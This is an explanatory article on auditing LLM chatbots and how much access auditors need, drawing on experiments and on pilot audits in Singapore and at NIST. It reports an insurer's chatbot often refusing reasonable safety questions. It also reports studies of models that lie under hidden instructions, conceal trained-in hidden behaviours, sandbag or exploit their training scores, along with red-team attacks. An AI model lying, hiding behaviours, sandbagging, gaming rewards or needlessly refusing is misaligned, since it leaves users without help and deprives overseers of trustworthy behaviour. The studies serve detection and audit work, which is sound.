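**Detecting manipulated answers.** In a test on another 1,500 small classifiers, a simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to the auditor's query with its answer to a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe's AUC for telling manipulated answers from honest ones stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to the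 hidden layers raised it by another 0.11, to about 0.69.

The benefit of access depended on how the developer cheated. In a variant where the developer didn't match the confidence of the two answers, an auditor could detect nearly every manipulation from the raw score alone.

A black-box auditor may still be able to catch a dishonest deployer despite Goyal and colleagues' result. Their probe had to classify each answer without any of that model's true answers for reference, but an auditor who uses check questions knows some of them.

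Only the lie-detection task involved language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive. In one lie, Llama said that Bishkek was not a city but a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the largest probe's average AUC across the four models.

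| What the probe could see | 100 training replies | 3,000 training replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer helped auditors more than having 30 times as many replies, and deeper layers added little. The size of the benefit varied between models. For Gemma, 3,000 replies with text alone gave an AUC of 0.925, almost the same as 100 replies with a hidden layer (0.930). For Qwen, the figures were 0.855 and 0.983, so no number of replies in the experiment made up for the missing access.

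The text-only scores also understate what a human auditor could do. The researchers kept only statements that each model normally judged correctly, and counted a wrong answer as a lie. An auditor who saw only the text could have identified a lie about whether Bishkek is a city by looking it up. The text-only probe couldn't look anything up, and its input was little more than a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply.

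Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other types of lie, the average AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, users said they wanted to do harm and asked multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a model lied by choosing a different letter from its usual answer. With full access, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, lower than with text and probabilities alone (0.57 and 0.56). The probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to deceive, and these conversations contained no such instruction.

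Two of the three tasks used tiny synthetic classifiers, and all the auditors were simulated. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 comparable classifiers, or from hundreds of labelled lies, and nobody auditing a city's chatbot has such a collection. But a real auditor can choose each question after reading the last reply, which the probes couldn't do. The experiments are good evidence that the value of access depends on the task, but their exact estimates of how much of one kind of access substitutes for another won't apply to a chatbot.

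### Queries alone on medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested auditing through queries alone on models trained with real data. They used the records of a large stroke trial to train eight models that predicted patients' outcomes, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The flaws included underestimating the risk for a subgroup and reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing about the planted flaws. It could only run calculations and request predictions.

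GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to look for. For two of the original models, Liu and Yang also compared audits with and without access to the weights. The AI auditor had to write a formula that imitated each model. Formulas written with access to the weights accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% for formulas written without it.

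This is an impressive result for queries, but the conditions were much easier than in a chatbot audit. The models had only 25 inputs and returned precise numerical scores, which amounts to grey-box access. Casper and colleagues' objection that nobody can cover all the inputs applies strongly to a model that accepts any message a tenant can type, but only weakly to one with 25 inputs. The AI auditor also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but below their threshold. In 15% of cases, they couldn't find the reported problem at all.

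### Searching for something hidden

Auditing is harder when a model has been trained to conceal a fault. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game in which four teams audited a model that secretly tried to exploit weaknesses in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found this objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

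The game is often cited as evidence for deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the API team a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had both weights and training data, so the outcome doesn't show which of the two they needed.

A later game has similar limits. One team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that one team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The team also couldn't repeat the game once it knew the answers. Some techniques that use the models' internals looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models to suspect.

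To get a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts each attempt with no memory of the last. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each attempt, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

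With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best results came from three tools that used a second model to generate many varied prompts:

- Writing the first words of the model's reply for it raised the success rate to 51.6%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Having the model continue plain text outside any conversation raised it to 58.0%.

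Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than these three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which altered the internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3% because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

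Sheshadri and colleagues call their three best tools "black-box", but those tools wouldn't work through the fictional city's chat window, where users can write only their own messages. Even the agent with ordinary chat could set the model's system prompt, so its 35.5% is probably higher than it could achieve as an outside auditor of an application.

Access also helps only if the auditor uses it well. In one setup, the agent could have the model continue plain text but had no second model to generate prompts, and in two thirds of its attempts it never tried the text-continuation tool. In other attempts, it had relevant evidence from the model's internal activity but didn't work out what it meant. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might benefit more from the same tools.

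Auditors who are allowed to retrain a model might avoid a long search for the right prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining with a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its developers haven't yet shown how it compares with other methods.

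Access to a model's internals helped more in the lie-detection experiment and the 2025 game, whereas better prompts helped more in AuditBench. One likely reason is that the lie-detecting probes were trained on labelled examples of lies, while the agent in AuditBench first had to work out what was wrong. The probes lost most of their advantage when the lies were unfamiliar. Internals may therefore be most useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular fault, and varied questions to one who doesn't.

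### The most useful extra access for each phase

None of these experiments tested an auditor who had access to a deployer's logs, retrieved passages or internal documents. The best guide to their value in the fictional audit is what the auditors couldn't find out in each phase without them.

| Phase | Most useful extra access | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logs of the model version and settings behind each reply | When the chatbot changed, and whether test accounts got special treatment |
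| Performance | Real questions from the chat logs | What tenants ask, in their own words and proportions |
| Robustness | Output probabilities | How close a decision was to going the other way |
| Fairness | Logs of real requests and decisions, with each tenant's group | Whether groups fare differently in real use |
| Explainability | System prompt and decision rules | Which criteria the city gave the chatbot |
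| Privacy | Retention schedules and access logs | Who reads the chats and how long they last |
| Security | List of tools, permissions and filters | What an attacker could reach after one success |

If the city wants to repair the chatbot as well as have it graded, retrieved passages may be more useful than chat logs in the performance phase, because they help trace wrong answers to their cause.

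Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the chatbot offers a certain tenant an appointment half the time. An auditor who repeats the request needs about 96 queries to estimate this probability to within 10 percentage points. If the model decides with a single word and the API returns that word's probability, one query is enough. One query is not enough if the model reasons before deciding, because the reasoning can vary between queries and change the probability.

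Access to the model's weights isn't the first choice for any phase of the audit. The city rents its model and has no weights to share, and an auditor couldn't learn from them which documents the search component found or who reads the chat logs. Weights would matter more if somebody suspected the provider of training the model to hide something. For such cases, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. For security testing, the auditor can get part of the benefit of having the weights, without anyone's permission, by developing attacks on an open-weight model and then trying them on the chatbot.

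## Reports of complete audits

Most of these experiments used simulated auditors or models that researchers had deliberately altered. In audits of real applications, testers usually had a few weeks, worked for a client with its own concerns, and could only partly inspect the application. Most of their published accounts describe the methods but not the results.

### An insurer's road-safety chatbot

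One of the most detailed accounts comes from Verify AI, the testing firm that calls access to final replies alone "no-box". In 2025, it audited a chatbot on the website of an unnamed multinational insurer, where anyone can ask for safe-driving advice without logging in. According to the case study that AI Verify Foundation published, the chatbot searches a public document of about 200 pages. The insurer kept the model confidential and didn't describe the chatbot's extra guardrails before the audit. The chatbot accepted at most 300 characters per message and stopped answering after ten queries in a row, which ruled out long hostile prompts and attacks that build up over many messages.

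The insurer mainly worried that bad driving advice would harm its reputation. Verify AI turned this worry into six testable risks: made-up answers, refusals of reasonable questions, conflicting answers to the same question, abusive content, neglect of particular regions or groups, and hostile prompts that get around the guardrails.

Verify AI used 10,000 ordinary queries to test the chatbot under the best conditions. The firm cut the document into passages of various sizes and had a language model write questions about them. An LLM judge compared each answer with the passage, and a program checked the citation. Another 100,000 queries were about safe-driving topics that the document did not cover, to test whether the chatbot would invent an answer, refuse or contradict itself. For the last 50,000, the firm trained several models to imitate the chatbot, used them to develop attacks, and sent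 the most promising attacks to the chatbot. These figures add up to 160,000, although the same account also mentions "several hundred thousand" queries.

The 10,000 ordinary queries average 50 per page of the document, so they provide less information than 10,000 independent queries would. If the correlation between queries about the same page were 0.1, they would be about as informative as 1,700 independent ones.

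Verify AI reports that made-up answers were frequent but hard to confirm as made up, because the auditors couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. An answer that doesn't match the passage the question was based on may still have support elsewhere in the document. Not seeing the retrieved passages also made finding the cause of a failure slow and uncertain.

The chatbot also often refused reasonable questions about safety, and many of the errors counted in its accuracy score were refusals. Refusals and wrong answers need different fixes. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 20 and gets 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 70%, but correcting every wrong answer would fix only a third of the failures, and fixing the rest would require looser guardrails.

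The insurer's technical team spent about 8 hours in meetings. Verify AI spent about 38 hours, including 20 on analysis, and it spent less than £1,000 on commercial models to generate test cases. This is very little for an audit of this size; the fictional city's lawyer would need 250 hours just to grade 3,000 replies. But Verify AI reports that its attacks took substantial design effort and computing power, so the 38 hours probably exclude much of the work behind its software.

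Twenty hours of analysis for 160,000 replies is less than half a second per reply, so people could have read only a small fraction of them. LLM judges did nearly all the grading. Verify AI had human graders check the judges and relied on those whose grades were most consistent, but it did not publish the judges' sensitivity or specificity.

Verify AI didn't publish any failure rates either. It described made-up answers only as "frequent", which could mean 5% or 50%. The tests ran on a staging copy of the chatbot, and Verify AI doesn't mention comparing this copy with the public version. Its account is therefore good evidence that a large audit can be done using only a chatbot's replies, but weak evidence about how well the insurer's chatbot works.

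### Singapore's pilot of 17 applications

The insurer's chatbot was one of 17 applications in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. They brought together the deployers and 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it. Twelve applications served staff, and five served customers or the public.

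The deployers decided which risks mattered most, and their priorities don't necessarily show where the applications were weakest. Inaccuracy, which included incomplete and inconsistent answers, was a priority for at least 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use were each a priority for at least nine. Unfair bias was a priority for at least five, and security and data leaks for at least three each.

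Testers used ready-made benchmarks in only five cases, fewer than any other method. They more often simulated unusual situations (ten cases), wrote questions for the particular application (nine) or attacked it (seven). They used LLM judges in 13 or 14 cases and human reviewers in about as many. The most common difficulty, reported by 13 participants, was finding suitable test data.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, partly because deciding what to test had taken much of the time. With 300 cases, a measured failure rate of 4% doesn't show whether an application meets a 5% limit. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours.

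The pilot's report also contains a mistake about sample sizes that could mislead auditors. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per category of risk. But 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. A 99.99% chance requires about 92,000 prompts.

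One of the report's four main recommendations is to "look under the hood", which means testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The best example is Changi General Hospital's application, which extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations according to standard guidelines. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with a medical expert's version. It then also checked the extracted facts, and whether the recommendation followed from them under the guidelines.

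Suppose a report lists three polyps and the application recommends the wrong date for the next examination. The fault is in the extraction if the application extracted only two polyps, and in the recommendation if it extracted all three. Softserve could run both extra checks with simple scripts, which made the audit less dependent on LLM judges.

IMDA and AI Verify Foundation wanted to learn how testers work, so they didn't ask for access to the test results. This may have made deployers more willing to take part, but the pilot can't show how often the 17 applications failed or which test methods found the most failures.

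### Changi Airport and MIND Interview

Changi Airport had two testing firms examine AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax*, one of them, the French firm PRISM Eval, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a staging copy. The firm's software revised the prompts based on the chatbot's replies, to elicit harmful content in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

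PRISM Eval measures robustness by the average number of steps its software needs to get a harmful reply. This measure is useful because it accounts for the attacker's effort, but no accepted standard specifies how many steps are enough for a public chatbot. The firm also compared AskMax with bare models, but acknowledged that they differ considerably from an application with its own filters and documents. PRISM Eval designed its software mainly for testing models, and concluded that future tests of applications need more attacks suited to the particular application.

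Guardrails AI tested AskMax for made-up answers, toxic language and needless refusals. The firm simulated about 100 conversations for each topic, using a separate copy of the chatbot with a snapshot of the airport's documents. It adjusted its three automated judges over three or four rounds to match criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its staff reviewed a sample of the results.

The case study describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust. That is enough to find common faults, but even if all 100 went well, the topic's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The testers also changed their priorities partway through when they noticed recurring patterns. This is a sensible way to search for problems, but a failure rate that combines conversations from before and after the change doesn't describe ordinary use.

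The airport and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the adversarial test, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to build and test the connection between the two systems. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform during the pilot, so the team had to rewrite its scripts. The plan included testing the chatbot, improving it and testing it again, but the case study doesn't report the results of either test.

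The test of MIND Interview, a tool that screens job candidates, had a much narrower purpose. The testing firm Fairly looked for bias by calculating impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The combined ratios can reveal bias that the separate ones miss. For example, a tool might select 40 of 100 White men, 20 of 100 White women, 20 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women would then have the same selection rate, 30%, and so would Black and White candidates, so both separate ratios would be 100%. But the lowest selection rate among the four combined groups would be 50% of the highest, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

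In its report on the pilot, AI Verify Foundation lists these ratios as the chosen measure but gives no values. It also notes that MIND Interview was meant for use by other companies. These companies may attract different candidates and set different requirements, so the tool would still need to be tested at each one even if it did well in the pilot.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA 0.1, the pilot of NIST's ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: describing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. NIST accessed the applications through an API.

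The tasks stand in for more serious risks. In the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain that plot spoilers represent information an application must withhold, such as details of dangerous biological materials. Using spoilers makes the test safe to run and publish. However, an application may withhold dangerous information better than it withholds spoilers, because providers train their models specifically to refuse dangerous requests.

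NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent fixed prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by suggesting a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes and then filled in a questionnaire. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

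Seven annotators graded 508 dialogues in NIST (2025), and the published counts show how much the grading procedure can affect the measured violation rate. Before calibration, which generally means getting graders to apply the criteria in the same way, the annotators recorded 185 rule violations, 445 cases without one, and 111 cases where they couldn't tell. The calibrated decisions include 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations make up 29% of the definite decisions in the first set and 18% in the second. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole difference.

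NIST combined the annotators' grades and the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published example scores for three unnamed applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

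*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these scores, which is to arrange the data in a tree and summarise them one level at a time. For application C, the model-testing score is the average of the annotators' scores on five questions, such as whether the application worked as claimed (9.00) and whether its reply addressed the request (7.00). The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. Readers can use the tree to trace a high score back to its source, which they can't do with a single percentage.

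Taking the highest level is cautious, but it also gives chance errors more influence, because a small sample is more likely to produce an extreme score. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that application C's highest scores come from small samples. Averaging its three levels would give 4.16 instead of 6.30. They warn against using the scores to rank the applications, which performed different tasks. The scores also don't yet include a measure of uncertainty.

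Surprisingly, application C did worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests about meals.

The first reason can't explain most of the gap. The annotators also graded the field-testing dialogues, and five of their questions were the same at all three levels. The averages for those five questions alone are 6.30 for model testing, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing. The annotators themselves found far fewer problems in the dialogues with ordinary users.

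The prompts are a more likely cause. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Another begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and a third asks why the ingredients don't include cheese. If NIST sent each prompt in a separate conversation, as the reference to isolated prompts suggests, the application had to explain why a recipe it had never given lacked cheese, which would confuse a person too. With only eight prompts, a few like these can largely determine the score.

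Application B shows the opposite pattern. Its risk score was lowest on the fixed prompts and highest with ordinary users, who found the application unhelpful and incomplete. Only 19 people took part in the field testing, so this result is uncertain as well. Still, an auditor who used only fixed prompts would have missed the users' dissatisfaction with B and perhaps exaggerated C's problems. The fictional auditor runs a similar risk, because most of the requests in the performance, robustness and fairness phases start a new conversation. The auditor could reduce this risk by using some of the performance queries for realistic conversations of several messages.

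NIST also chose which questions would count towards the risk score after testing had finished. This is acceptable in a pilot meant to develop a method, but in an audit it would let the auditor choose the questions that give the preferred result. NIST says future evaluators can make this choice at the design stage.

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. The 2025 report describes one completed pilot, while the manual sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for an AI application. This makes the approach easier for other organisations to adopt, but the *ARIA Program Overview* states that NIST didn't design the programme for oversight or certification.

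### Coverage, effort and disclosure

None of these audits covered all six qualities. The table lists the main subjects of each one, leaving out the stand-ins in NIST's tasks.

| Audit | Qualities tested | Size | Reported effort | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify AI, road safety | Performance, robustness, fairness, security | 160,000 queries | About 46 hours | General findings, no rates |
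| PRISM Eval, AskMax | Security | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a developer's week | None |
| Guardrails AI, AskMax | Performance | About 100 conversations per topic | Not stated | None |
| Fairly, MIND Interview | Fairness | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| NIST, ARIA 0.1 | Performance, security | 508 annotated dialogues | 7 annotators, 51 red teamers, 19 field testers | Example scores for three applications, prompts and questionnaires |

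The biggest gap in these audits is explainability. Verify AI checked whether the chatbot cited the right passage, but none of the testers reports checking whether an application's stated reasons determined its decisions. Such a check would be especially useful for a hiring tool, because a rejected candidate may act on the reason they receive. The table also includes no privacy tests, although other testers in the Singapore pilot looked for data leaks.

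The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an audit takes. Verify AI sent about six times as many queries as PRISM Eval but reported less than half as many hours. Automated queries take little effort once the connection works, whereas agreeing on criteria, finding field testers and having people grade the replies take time. The reported hours are also hard to compare, because some include the deployer's work and report writing while others may leave out years of software development.

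Few accounts let readers check the conclusions. NIST's is the most useful for this, because readers can examine the prompts, recalculate the scores and notice, for instance, that some prompts may have been unfair to application C. Verify AI could have told readers much more about the insurer's chatbot by publishing four figures: the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals among the 10,000 ordinary queries, and the judge's error rate. Those figures wouldn't have revealed Verify AI's attack methods or the insurer's name.

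A handful of such accounts can't show how well LLM applications perform in general. The organisations agreed to take part, and a company that expects a bad result has less reason to agree. In Singapore, the deployers also chose the risks to be tested, and the case studies rely largely on the testers' descriptions of their own work. The pilot also aimed to lay the foundations for a market in outside testing, which gave the testing firms a commercial reason to present their methods favourably. Under the draft ARIA plan, by contrast, NIST would name the participants, who could not advertise their involvement or make claims about their performance.
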